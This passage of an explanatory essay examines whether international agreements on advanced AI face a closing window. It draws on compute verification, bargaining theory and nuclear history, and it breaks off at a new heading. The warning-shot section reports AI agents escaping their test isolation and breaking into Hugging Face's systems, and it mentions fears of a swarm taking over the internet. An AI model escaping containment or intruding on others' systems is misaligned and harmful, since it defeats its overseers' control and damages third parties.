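# Windows for international agreement on advanced AI

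## The claim that AI agreements have a closing window

Researchers, AI companies and former officials have proposed international agreements on advanced artificial intelligence that range from a crisis hotline between Washington and Beijing to a worldwide ban on systems smarter than people. Many of the proposals' supporters argue that governments can reach such an agreement only for a limited time, after which too many actors will have the technology or those leading its development will have too much to lose. If they are right, a government that waits for better evidence may miss its chance, but a mistaken deadline could push states into a bad treaty or add urgency to a policy that its backers wanted anyway. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China, where companies do most of the leading work.

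### What a window is and how it closes

A window for agreement is a limited period in which states could conclude an agreement that would be impossible, or possible only on much worse terms, before or after it. People who warn that time is running out seldom explain what made a deal possible in the first place. Most of them want a binding agreement, one that creates legal obligations between states. Declarations, dialogues and voluntary pledges require less of states, which may be able to agree on them at a time when they could not conclude a treaty.

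Windows for agreement close through diffusion or entrenchment. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first holder to other states, firms and individuals. It adds parties whose consent a deal needs and places that inspectors must search. Entrenchment is the process by which a leader's position, investments or rules become too hard to reverse. It can close a window even if the number of parties stays small, because the leader, whose consent matters most, no longer needs or wants an agreement.

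Export controls on advanced chips slow diffusion, but they may speed up entrenchment by widening the leader's margin. A government that uses them could therefore delay one cause of the window closing while hastening the other.

In *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay in China Focus, Charlie Andrade uses the US-China trade war to illustrate how diffusion makes rules harder to enforce. Washington's trade controls had to control some 50,000 exporters, and firms rerouted their business. Frontier AI is concentrated in perhaps two dozen organisations across the two countries, and a government can summon their chief executives by name. Andrade expects foreign sales and open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are published, so anyone with the hardware can run them) to make AI harder to control in this way. He suggests that a rule that would bind today may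 not bind in five years, but he gives no measurements to support that figure.

### Why the size of the computers matters

The idea of a deadline owes much to the way companies build AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. To train one, a developer runs vast quantities of data through it and repeatedly makes small adjustments to its internal parameters, which number hundreds of billions or more. Engineers measure the calculation this takes, called training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic. Training requires thousands of specialised chips running together, which fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity.

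That gives a suspicious government something to look for. Verification, or checking that other parties are keeping an agreement, is much easier when the forbidden activity needs scarce equipment in a known place. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, designed a draft treaty around this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the compute of training runs, track the chips and restrict research that would lead to superintelligence. Inspectors would rely on supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice visits. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that most AI chips come from one designer, Nvidia,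 and one manufacturer, TSMC, which uses machines that only ASML makes.

Scher and colleagues believe that the plan would be "technically sufficient" if states carried it out today, but they identify several developments that could undermine it. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year as algorithms improved, so the clusters that inspectors must watch keep shrinking, and ordinary consumer computers would eventually suffice. A single invention can bring years of such progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven. There will also be more chips in more places, and governments may build large secret facilities, though probably none exist yet. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, a treaty must also police the running of models, which takes far more intrusive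 inspection.

Every item on that list is a form of diffusion or makes diffusion harder to see. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that if the great powers began tracking all AI chips tomorrow, a secret data centre would be much less likely later. On this reasoning, states can lose the chance to verify a treaty years before they are ready to negotiate one.

The MIRI position has a weakness that its proponents acknowledge. They say in the same abstract that the political will does not exist, so the window they describe is open only in a technical sense. The claim also depends heavily on the word "today". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) kept the sentence unchanged in the conference version eight months later, although by their own argument the technical situation should have deteriorated by then. They may well still be right, but the claim is hard to test if its deadline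 moves with the publication date.

### Before a clear leader emerges

While two rivals do not know which of them will come out ahead, each has a reason to insure itself against losing. This "veil of uncertainty" makes a fair rule easier to accept. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives the most careful version of this argument and quantifies it. The essay is about deals made before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at all cognitive work.

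Suppose that the United States and China each control 10 units of resources, and that each has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that would let it take nearly everything. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Suppose also that each side values every tenfold increase equally, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth the same to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, while a deal to split the future evenly would guarantee each 5,000.

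A side with probability *p* of winning values the gamble at 10,000 raised to the power *p*. That figure is below 5,000 until *p* reaches about 0.92, so Forethought finds an even split feasible at any odds between roughly 8% and 92%. Beyond that range, the favourite wants more than half. At 99%, it would hold out for about 9,100 of the 10,000 units, and the weaker side would still do better to accept the remainder than to gamble. In this model, the terms get worse for the weaker side as the other pulls ahead, but the window stays open because some deal is better for both sides until the outcome is certain.

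Forethought nonetheless concludes that states will make such deals "early, or never". Part of the reason is the commitment problem, which makes it hard to reach agreement when a party that grows stronger cannot be held to its earlier promise. A state that becomes confident it can take everything by breaking the deal has every reason to do so, and no court has authority over it. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small breaches, hand enforcement to AI systems that neither can overrule, or build a joint force to police the terms. It admits that these remedies would be untested early on, when the deal is worth most.

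The calculation assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If Washington and Beijing each put their own chances at 95%, each would demand about 6,300 of the 10,000 units, and no split could satisfy both. The example also concerns dividing future wealth and power rather than limiting training, so it supports a safety treaty only by analogy.

If the argument is right, states should make their most generous offers while the race looks open, and a state that pulls ahead should lose interest in an agreement. Treaties that a clear leader accepted on equal terms would be evidence against the argument. So would a long, close race in which neither side offered anything. That possibility is uncomfortable for the argument's proponents because the current race is fairly close.

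### After a warning shot

Other writers hope that a warning shot will prompt governments to act. A warning shot is an event that makes a larger danger, in this literature human extinction, evident to governments and the public without being a catastrophe on that scale. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI-risk firm Gladstone AI, imagines a rogue system that cuts power to 93 million people for a month and kills two million. Harris expects Trump to meet with Xi immediately afterwards. MIRI also lists a crisis or near miss among the things that could create the missing political will, and notes that governments often find the will for a policy suddenly.

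The most often cited precedent is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Chris McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantive before the crisis, and that nine months after it the two countries signed the Hotline Agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty. McGuire worked on arms control at the State Department and led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council. He thinks Chinese leaders are sceptical of arms control partly because they never went through a similar crisis.

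*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a formal reason to doubt that a frightening accident would reduce the pressure to deploy AGI first. In its model of a race to AGI, each player compares the payoff from deploying first with the payoff from following. A disaster harms each player just as much whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out of the comparison. An accident that teaches the players that disaster is worse than they had thought therefore leaves the pressure to deploy first unchanged. The pressure can even rise if a player thinks its own deployment is more likely to go well than its rival's.

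The model has an exception, though, for a shock severe enough that governments respond by imposing liability on developers or making the winner share its gains. That exception covers most of what the warning-shot camp hopes for, since a treaty is one way to change the payoffs. The remaining dispute is whether frightened governments do build such institutions, and the history of disasters is better evidence on that than a model.

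Whether the tools for an agreement are ready also matters. Harris says the technology to verify a Chinese slowdown with confidence does not exist today. If he is right, a disaster could create the will for a deal that nobody can check. Scher and colleagues call it essential to have measures ready for negotiation and rapid adoption once world leaders decide to act.

A modest test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, treats the incident as a warning to the whole industry. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposes embedded outside evaluators, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination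 with authoritarian governments, and he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But the incident killed nobody, so a weak response from governments would be little evidence against a theory that predicts agreement only after a serious fright. Stronger evidence would be a record of large disasters that produced no treaties, or that sped up the programmes responsible.

### During a brief monopoly

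In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. China Books Review's *Before parity*, written that month, treats the model as the start of a brief monopoly, a period when only one state or firm has a decisive capability that others are expected to match. According to the essay, Amodei estimated that Chinese and open-source developers would match Mythos within six to twelve months.

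The essay recommends that the United States use that time to establish good habits. Washington would accept the principle that whenever a new model crosses a defined capability threshold, its owner gives everyone a period to repair their defences. Beijing would promise the same restraint if a Chinese model later moved ahead. As an incentive, Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos to test the code of important Chinese firms for weaknesses. The leader has something to offer while its monopoly lasts, and it has a reason to write rules now, because they will later restrain the state that catches up with it.

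Yet the same essay says that, if nuclear history is any guide, a credible conversation about governance and control must wait until Beijing has comparable capabilities. The two statements are consistent if norms can be set during a monopoly but binding controls must wait for parity, in which case a monopoly is the wrong time to seek a treaty. The United States sought one during its atomic monopoly, with the Baruch Plan of 1946, and failed.

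*US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, a commentary in the state-run Global Times, raises an objection Beijing is likely to make, that the language of arms control could write existing technological disparities into international rules. The claim for this window therefore depends on followers sometimes accepting limits while they are still behind.

### Keep the lead first

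A rival school thinks an agreement should come second to keeping a lead in AI. The fullest case is in Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026). The company wants the United States and its allies to use their advantage in computing power to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, so that democracies shape the rules and norms for AI. According to one analysis the paper cites, Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. American models were nevertheless only "several months" ahead, which Anthropic attributes to talent and two workarounds. Chinese laboratories smuggle restricted chips or rent them in foreign data centres, and they train their own models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). The paper argues that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing both routes.

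Anthropic also uses the phrase "window of opportunity", but to mean the chance to secure that lead. Agreement, or at least talks, would come later, because the company says that safety talks with China go best when America has a large advantage. It argues that when rivals are close, companies skip safety precautions and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind, whereas a comfortable lead leaves room for caution. This is a plausible account of why a leader could show restraint, but it does little to explain why a state two years behind would accept limits. Anthropic also competes with the laboratories that these measures would slow.

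McGuire starts from the only official US–China dialogue on AI under Biden, held in 2024. Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He concludes that China sees safety talks as a way to catch up, and that it will not bind itself while it believes it can close the American lead, which he puts at eight months. He thinks Washington could change China's mind by letting it catch up and hoping for good faith, by widening the lead, or by waiting for an AI version of the Cuban missile crisis. He recommends widening the lead through "maximum pressure" on export controls, which might extend it to 18 or 24 months, while keeping talks limited to safety. He argues that if China felt far behind and threatened, it would welcome even modest limits on American AI, and would keep its word because superior American models could detect cheating.

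This mechanism is real, but it conflicts with the idea that the window comes before a clear leader emerges. Forethought expects the favourite to want more and offer less as its odds improve. McGuire's argument requires the favourite to still accept constraints after it has won the upper hand, but he gives it little reason to do so beyond the shared danger of terrorists with AI-designed weapons. He also holds that an agreement with China today would be impossible to verify, while Scher and colleagues call verification practical. China Books Review expects a widening gap to have a different effect, with China's incentive for sabotage growing the further behind it believes itself to be.

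By September 2026 Amodei was calling for a slower pace, but Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he still wanted democracies to keep their lead over China while they slowed down.

### No window, or the wrong time to use one

Some observers think there is no right moment for an agreement, because great powers do not bind themselves on a technology that could decide which of them dominates. Kumari reports that Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins", and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* records his opposition in November 2026 to "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The Global Times commentary says China will not give up its right to develop advanced technology. Even Harris, who expects a disaster to bring Trump and Xi together, calls a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. The two presidents did agree in November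 that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this.

Statements like these show that neither government wants a treaty now, which almost everyone accepts, but they are weaker evidence about what either would do after a shock or a change in the balance of power. The 1963 test ban is the obvious difficulty for the strong version of this view, since two hostile powers did bind themselves on nuclear weapons. A defender can reply that the ban restricted testing and left both arsenals in place. A binding limit on a capability that the signatories still regarded as decisive would refute the view.

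A separate objection is that early agreement, though possible, would be unwise. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows which scale of training produces a dangerous model, and they set their limits low for that reason. A rule written without that knowledge may forbid harmless work or miss the real danger, and it may then stay in force for a very long time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that the last significant agreement on outer space has stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. The paper uses this example to argue for shaping such rules early, but it supports waiting equally well. Forethought compares hasty deals to the Russian privatisation vouchers of the 1990s, which most citizens sold for trivial sums because they could not judge what they held.

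Several proposals try to secure an early agreement while keeping its rules flexible. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) outlines a two-stage treaty whose first stage ends once experts have specified what adequate preparation for advanced AI means. It follows the model of the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, except that restrictions would apply from the start, because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion. Forethought points to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, but warns about expiry dates. If one side has grown stronger by the time of renegotiation, the new terms will reflect its strength, and both sides have a reason to race as the date approaches. Flexible rules therefore lose some of the advantages of an early agreement.

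### Four questions for the evidence

The disagreements above depend on factual questions that history, theory and measurement can partly settle. The same four questions apply to each kind of evidence.

1. **Does the window exist?** A failed negotiation does not show that no deal was available, and a signed treaty does not show that its moment was special. The evidence has to identify terms that both sides would have accepted in one period and refused in another.
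2. **How long does it last?** The answer means little without the time that negotiation takes. New treaties can take years, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* doubts that even superintelligence would speed them up dramatically. A monopoly of six to twelve months could end before the delegations had agreed on definitions.
3. **What closes it?** Diffusion calls for early tracking of chips and limits on their spread. Entrenchment calls for binding the leader while it is still unsure of winning, and stronger export controls could then do harm. After a warning shot there is a third candidate, which is that people stop being afraid.
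4. **Can it reopen?** If a crisis or a return to parity can restore the chance of a deal, a missed window costs years of added risk, and a state can afford to refuse bad terms. If spread or dominance is permanent, a flawed early treaty may be better than none.

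## Bargaining theory on when rivals can agree

Political scientists have learned most about why agreements fail by studying war. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so two states that could foresee the outcome would both do better to settle on it in advance. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) concludes that a state's reasons for fighting explain little unless one also shows what stopped the two sides from finding a settlement that each would have preferred. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask the same question about arms races. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and rivals could in principle have reached the same outcome by negotiation for much less.

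If a race to build advanced AI leaves both sides worse off than an agreement would, for example because they spend more money, take less care over safety or run a greater risk of catastrophe, then it raises the same question as other costly conflicts, which is why rivals fail to reach a deal that would benefit both.

### What an agreement saves

In Fearon's example, two parties must divide $100, and either can force a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them at least $31. Fearon calls the set of such splits the bargaining range. More generally, if party A would win with probability *p*, and fighting would cost A and B fractions *a* and *b* of the prize, the range for A's share runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. A change in *p* shifts this range without narrowing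 it, unless *p* is close to 0 or 1.

In a technology race the loser usually keeps something. In an invented example, the winner takes 80 of a prize of 100, the loser gets 20, and racing costs each side 10. A side with probability *p* of winning then values the race at 10 + 60*p*.

| What the two sides believe | Value of racing to A | Value of racing to B | A's share in deals both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
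| Both think the odds are even | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| Both think A has a 90% chance | 64 | 16 | 64 to 84 |
| Each thinks its own chance is 70% | 52 | 52 | none |

When the sides agree about the odds, racing is worth 80 to them jointly and a deal is worth 100, so a deal always gives them an extra 20 to share. If the race is even, both sides do better with an equal split than by racing. If A has a 90% chance of winning, it wants at least 64, and B should accept a lopsided deal because it expects only 16 from racing. As in Forethought's model, nothing so far closes a window for agreement.

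Some prizes, perhaps including a decisive lead in AI, may be impossible to split. Fearon doubts that this is often the real obstacle to agreement, since states can link issues, pay each other or draw lots. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that even when a prize is indivisible, there are agreements that both sides prefer to fighting, but neither can be sure the other will abide by them.

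### Overconfidence and the veil of uncertainty

The last row of the table shows overconfidence, which also rules out a deal in Forethought's model. With these numbers, no deal is possible once the rivals' estimates of their own chances add up to more than about 133%, so two rivals that each put their chances at 60% could still agree.

Fearon argues that fully rational governments with the same information could not hold such conflicting estimates. Either they are misjudging the situation or at least one knows something the other does not. A government with good private news could try to share it, but its rival would suspect exaggeration, because every government wants to look strong when it bargains. Proof can also give away useful information. A company could show that it is ahead by demonstrating an unreleased model, but this would tell competitors what is possible. Fearon suspects that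 misjudgement may matter more than secrecy. He knows of no clear case in which a leader in a crisis concluded from an opponent's firmness that their own side was less likely to win.

The hope that uncertainty helps rivals agree comes from a different line of work. In 1985, the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan developed the idea of a "veil of uncertainty". Unlike the people imagined by the philosopher John Rawls, who choose rules without knowing their own place in society, Brennan and Buchanan's bargainers know who they are but cannot predict how a lasting rule will affect them. The political scientist Oran Young applied this idea to international regimes, the rules by which states manage a shared problem. *The Politics of International Regime Formation* (Young, 1989) describes the creation of regimes as "institutional bargaining" and draws on cases from natural resources and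 the environment.

*Transnational Public Goods* (2001) models the veil using game theory. It finds self-enforcing arrangements for public goods that depend most on the smallest contributions. AI safety is partly this kind of good, because carelessness in one country could harm all of them. But the winner of an AI race also gains a private prize, which makes AI a harder case.

Before a clear leader emerges, the prospects for agreement therefore depend on whether the rivals are unsure who will win or each privately confident of winning, and an outsider cannot tell which from the fact that the race is open. Where overconfidence is the main obstacle, the emergence of a leader can open a window for agreement instead of closing it. For example, rivals A and B might each begin by believing they have a 70% chance of winning, which makes a deal impossible. If a year of results then convinces both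 that A has a 90% chance, a deal becomes possible on terms that favour A.

But better information does not always help rivals agree. Powell points out that Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure of his aims, and became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of them.

Doubt about a rival's intentions works differently from doubt about who will win. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that arms agreements become more likely when domestic upheaval makes a state's intentions harder to judge. Governments that used to rely on informal trust hedge by agreeing to light written rules for exchanging information. Governments that had expected each other to cheat see a new chance of cooperation and will risk an agreement if it includes intrusive monitoring. Her example of the second case is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Reagan's advisers were arguing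 over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate, and Gorbachev's were trying to interpret the president's political troubles. If she is right, a change of leadership in Washington or Beijing could create an opening for agreement at any point in the AI race, even after one side has pulled ahead.

### The commitment problem

Suppose both sides in the even race expect A's chance of winning to rise to 90% next year. Both would like to sign an equal split today, but next year A could walk away and race for an expected 64. A will then demand at least 64, leaving B with at most 36. Racing now at even odds is worth 40 to B, so B races, and each side gets an expected 40 instead of the 50 it would have had under the equal split.

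This is the commitment problem. Both sides know the odds and hide nothing, and neither is unusually greedy. The deal fails only because nobody can stop A from using its new strength. In Fearon's formal version, A's probability of winning a war rises from *p*₁ to *p*₂ and then stays there. B attacks at the start if δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)², where *c* is B's cost of war and δ, a number below 1, measures how much B values the future. The closer δ is to 1, the smaller the shift in power that leads to war.

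Powell found a simpler rule behind this and several other models. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus that agreement would save. In the illustration, A's value of racing rises by 24, from 40 to 64, and the surplus is only 20. If both sides expected A's chance to rise to 75% instead, the shift would be 15 and the deal would hold, but above about 83% it would fail. Powell also points out that patient states fight over tiny shifts only if war is treated as a one-off cost, which is negligible beside an endless stream of future benefits. If war instead destroys a fixed fraction of those benefits, the shift has to be substantial, more than 25 percentage points when the fraction is a fifth.

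Speed matters because the obstacle to agreement is the size of the shift in power from one period to the next. The same total shift does less harm if it comes in small steps, because the parties can renegotiate after each one. Agreement is harder in a race where capability doubles between two rounds of talks. On this reasoning, a window closes when the rivals come to expect a large and rapid shift, which may happen well before the shift itself.

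A brief monopoly creates the problem in reverse. Suppose that A has a 90% chance of winning today, but both sides expect B to catch up within a year. Pressing its advantage now is worth 64 to A. Once B has caught up, it can leave any lopsided deal and race, which is worth 40 to it. A can therefore count on keeping at most 60 from a deal, so it does better to press its advantage now. A has leverage today, but it cannot use that leverage to hold B to a deal after B catches up. A may also misjudge how long its monopoly will last, as Washington did before the Soviet atomic test of 1949. If both sides instead expect the monopoly to grow into permanent dominance, B cannot trust A's promises.

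Terms are therefore most likely to last if B would still accept them as the leader's equal. This favours reciprocal rules, such as the warning period for new models proposed in China Books Review, over a treaty that freezes the leader's advantage.

The argument so far treats each state as a single actor. Powell also models a government whose ruling faction is more likely to stay in power if the country fights and wins. That faction may choose war even when the country as a whole would do better with a settlement. An AI company whose value depends on being first, or a president who has promised to win the race, could similarly have reason to refuse a deal that would benefit their country.

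### Closing windows and preventive attack

The commitment problem also explains why talk of closing windows can be dangerous. Stephen Van Evera argued that a state whose relative power is about to fall is tempted to strike while it still can, and that diplomacy offers it little because a rival that is growing stronger may not honour an agreement. Fearon credits Van Evera's 1984 dissertation with the fullest earlier treatment of that point, and adds that the declining state may strike even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia could in principle have promised restraint in the Balkans, but the promise was not worth making because nobody could have held Russia to it once it was stronger.

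Richard Ned Lebow argued in a 1984 article that states seldom go to war to exploit a window of opportunity. Governments often let favourable moments pass, and some go to war when their military prospects are poor. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the atomic bomb, nor during its later lead in hydrogen bombs. The historian A. J. P. Taylor took nearly the opposite view, that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon's view is between the two. He cites Jack Levy's finding that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war on their own, and thinks that in 1914 they made Berlin more willing to risk a crisis, though it still hoped Russia would back down.

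*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before any state develops it. Lebow's historical record suggests the risk is somewhat lower. Sabotage, cyberattacks and reckless acceleration are less drastic than war as ways to act on the same fear, and they seem likelier. Still, people who campaign for a treaty by announcing that the last chance for a fair deal is about to expire should consider that a government that believes them, but does not get a treaty, has also learned when it would have to act against its rival.

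### What a warning shot changes

In the illustration, suppose a warning shot, such as an accident, raises both sides' estimate of the cost of racing to 20 each. Rivals who each give themselves a 70% chance of winning now value the race at 42, so an equal split works again. The surplus from agreeing doubles to 40, which exceeds the shift of 24 that broke the earlier deal. A serious enough accident can therefore ease the problems of both overconfidence and commitment.

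An accident has to frighten both sides to make an even split possible. If only B raises its estimate of the cost while A still thinks that racing costs 10, A will hold out for at least 52 and B will have to accept less than half. An accident can also make a deal harder by showing how powerful the technology is. Suppose both sides now think that the winner would take 95 and the loser 5. Even at the higher cost, each values the race at 48, and the room for a deal shrinks from 16 to 4. The cost estimates may also fall again as memories fade, and a deal that depended on fear then becomes unstable unless the parties have created some way to sustain it.

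Fear also does little to prevent cheating. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not help them, because the victim of the first betrayal cannot retaliate. He shows that a large advantage from striking first can rule out every self-enforcing agreement, even though both sides would still prefer peace. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* raises a similar objection to warning shots, which is that a disaster that harms everyone equally does not change who gains by moving first. A warning shot makes more deals worth signing, but those deals still have to be made hard to break.

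### What inspectors see

Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely accept enough inspection to prevent cheating. In their model, one state could secretly arm and another wants to be sure that it does not. Monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so many other secrets that the inspecting state would gain more from exploiting them than from keeping the deal. If no level of access meets both conditions, no agreement is possible.

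Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether the other side was complying, a deal acceptable to both sides would always exist, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a violation would bring the same response at the same speed as open arming would without a deal, and both sides would save money in the meantime. This result depends on the deal leaving each side as ready to respond as before, which an AI treaty that disbanded research teams or scrapped chips might not do.

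Iraq is the most striking case. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, but he obstructed inspections until the war of 2003. The inspectors needed to see his palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons, which also protected his life. The United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had already placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons. A refusal to open a data centre could be equally ambiguous, since the building may hold military work, commercial secrets or evidence of who stole a model.

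States have signed agreements when they could check compliance from outside, or when they found a way to make inspections less revealing. Between the world wars they limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could count in the shipyards. They failed to limit armies and aircraft, partly because Britain did not want France to discover how weak British defences were. A proposed freeze on nuclear arms failed in 1964, but by the time of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, states could check a similar agreement by satellite. For the INF Treaty, American negotiators gave up their demand for inspections "anytime anywhere" and designed a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

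Technology can therefore reopen a window for agreement, so one that closes may not stay closed. A device that confirmed how a cluster of chips was running, without copying the model or the data, would do for AI what that sensor did for missiles. Coe and Vaynman also suggest that a third party trusted by both sides could see everything and report only violations.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines which technologies make agreement hardest. Almost all military technology has civilian counterparts, so the paper considers how easily an observer can tell the two apart and how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two are hard to distinguish, and they see more unrelated activity when the technology is widely used. Across the 24 technologies studied, agreements almost never emerged where military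 and civilian versions look alike and are in use everywhere. Drones, cyber weapons and space systems fall into this "dead zone". Nuclear technology is also hard to tell apart, but few activities depend on it, so states could accept intrusive inspections without exposing much else.

Advanced AI looks like a strong candidate for the dead zone, because the same model can write software for a bank or look for weaknesses in an enemy's network, and firms and ministries are adopting such models widely. A ban on military uses would be very hard to verify. A limit on training compute, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, avoids part of the problem, because inspectors need to measure only the size of a run, not determine its purpose. But it also forbids useful civilian work. If algorithms go on improving as Scher and colleagues describe, the runs that matter will also get smaller and easier to hide.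 Inspectors would then have to enter more buildings and see more secrets, which would narrow the range of acceptable deals even if neither government changed its mind.

### Can anyone make the promise hold?

One remedy for the commitment problem is to move in stages. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that gives military strength. Every concession leads to another demand, yet the states never fight as long as each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. They do fight if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts it enough. Staged limits on AI might work in the same way while progress is gradual, and fail when one more step would let the leader automate its own research. Staging also does little for fairness. In the model, the weaker state avoids war but gives ground round after round, because each new demand leaves it just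 indifferent between yielding and fighting.

The rising side can also make the shift in power smaller. Fearon notes that a state that expects to grow stronger may gain by giving away some of its new strength, and that European powers once let rivals take territory to offset the powers' own conquests. In the illustration, A could keep its odds below 83%, or give B something outside the prize, worth at least 4, that A could not take back. Access to chips or to a strong model might work. McGuire's advice to widen the American lead first conflicts with this remedy because it makes the promised restraint harder to believe.

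Verification exposes secret cheating, but in Fearon's and Powell's models the stronger side breaks the deal openly. Inspections help with this commitment problem mainly when the agreement prevents a shift in power by limiting its source, because inspectors can then check that the shift has not begun. A cap on AI training does this, but a promise to share the benefits of AI later does not, and no inspector can verify such a promise in advance.

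Detection also has to lead to a response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington has typically been "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wanted to protect the negotiating process. If that is right, the threat of punishment that sustains agreements in Coe and Vaynman's model is weaker in practice. States could write automatic penalties into a treaty, though a government unwilling to confront a violator could still decline to apply them.

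A leader might instead try to show that it will not abuse its position. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. They see this as one way to reduce the risk of preventive war, but do not claim it is the best. The simplest measure is for a government to tie its own hands, for example with a public pledge that would be embarrassing to break. They doubt this would be enough, because an aggressive government could make the pledge and break it once it was dominant, when the gains would far outweigh any embarrassment. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

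Patell and Guest separate two difficulties with pledges of restraint. Incentives that look strong today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and more powerful. Intentions also change, as officials leave or power alters the ones who stay, so a sincere pledge is a poor guide to what the next administration will do. They therefore also consider steps that would make abuse difficult or impossible, which they call foreclosure guarantees. Some of the measures they consider work through the AI systems themselves, such as writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that govern a model's behaviour, or using hardware to keep models from having certain capabilities. Others concern personnel, oversight of secret programmes and war powers. They think credible restraint would be very difficult in the hardest case, where the United States is certain to obtain such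 power alone, and that it might need technical breakthroughs as well as a large policy effort.

Real rivals are unlikely to be certain that they face a permanent loss. They may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, that it would use the advantage against them, or that the advantage would last. Restraint then has to persuade them only that war is not worth the risk, and only until the balance changes again. This weakens the commitment problem more than the formal models suggest, because those models assume that everyone can see the shift coming. It also means that reassurance works best early, before a rival becomes certain of that loss.

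Companies complicate this kind of signalling. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as an extension of American state power. China may therefore judge American restraint partly by what private laboratories do, including work the US government neither ordered nor controls.

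## The nuclear control proposals of 1944 to 1946

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet test in 1949. In that time it offered to give up its bombs, plants and secrets if every other state accepted international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union refused the terms. No other episode comes as close to testing whether a state can turn a brief monopoly into a binding agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the period for lessons about AI and call it a rare moment when influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up. They also warn that it is a single case and that one large shock might have changed the result, so they put more weight on how officials reasoned than on the outcome.

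An atomic bomb works by fission. A neutron splits a heavy atom, which releases energy and more neutrons, and these split further atoms. Engineers in 1945 had two materials that could sustain this reaction fast enough to explode. They separated uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, from the common form at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and made plutonium by exposing ordinary uranium to neutrons in reactors at Hanford, Washington. Reactors also produce heat that can generate electricity. A country that mines and enriches uranium and runs reactors for electricity has therefore done much of the work of making a bomb, and most of the arguments of 1946 stemmed from this overlap.

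### Approaching Moscow early

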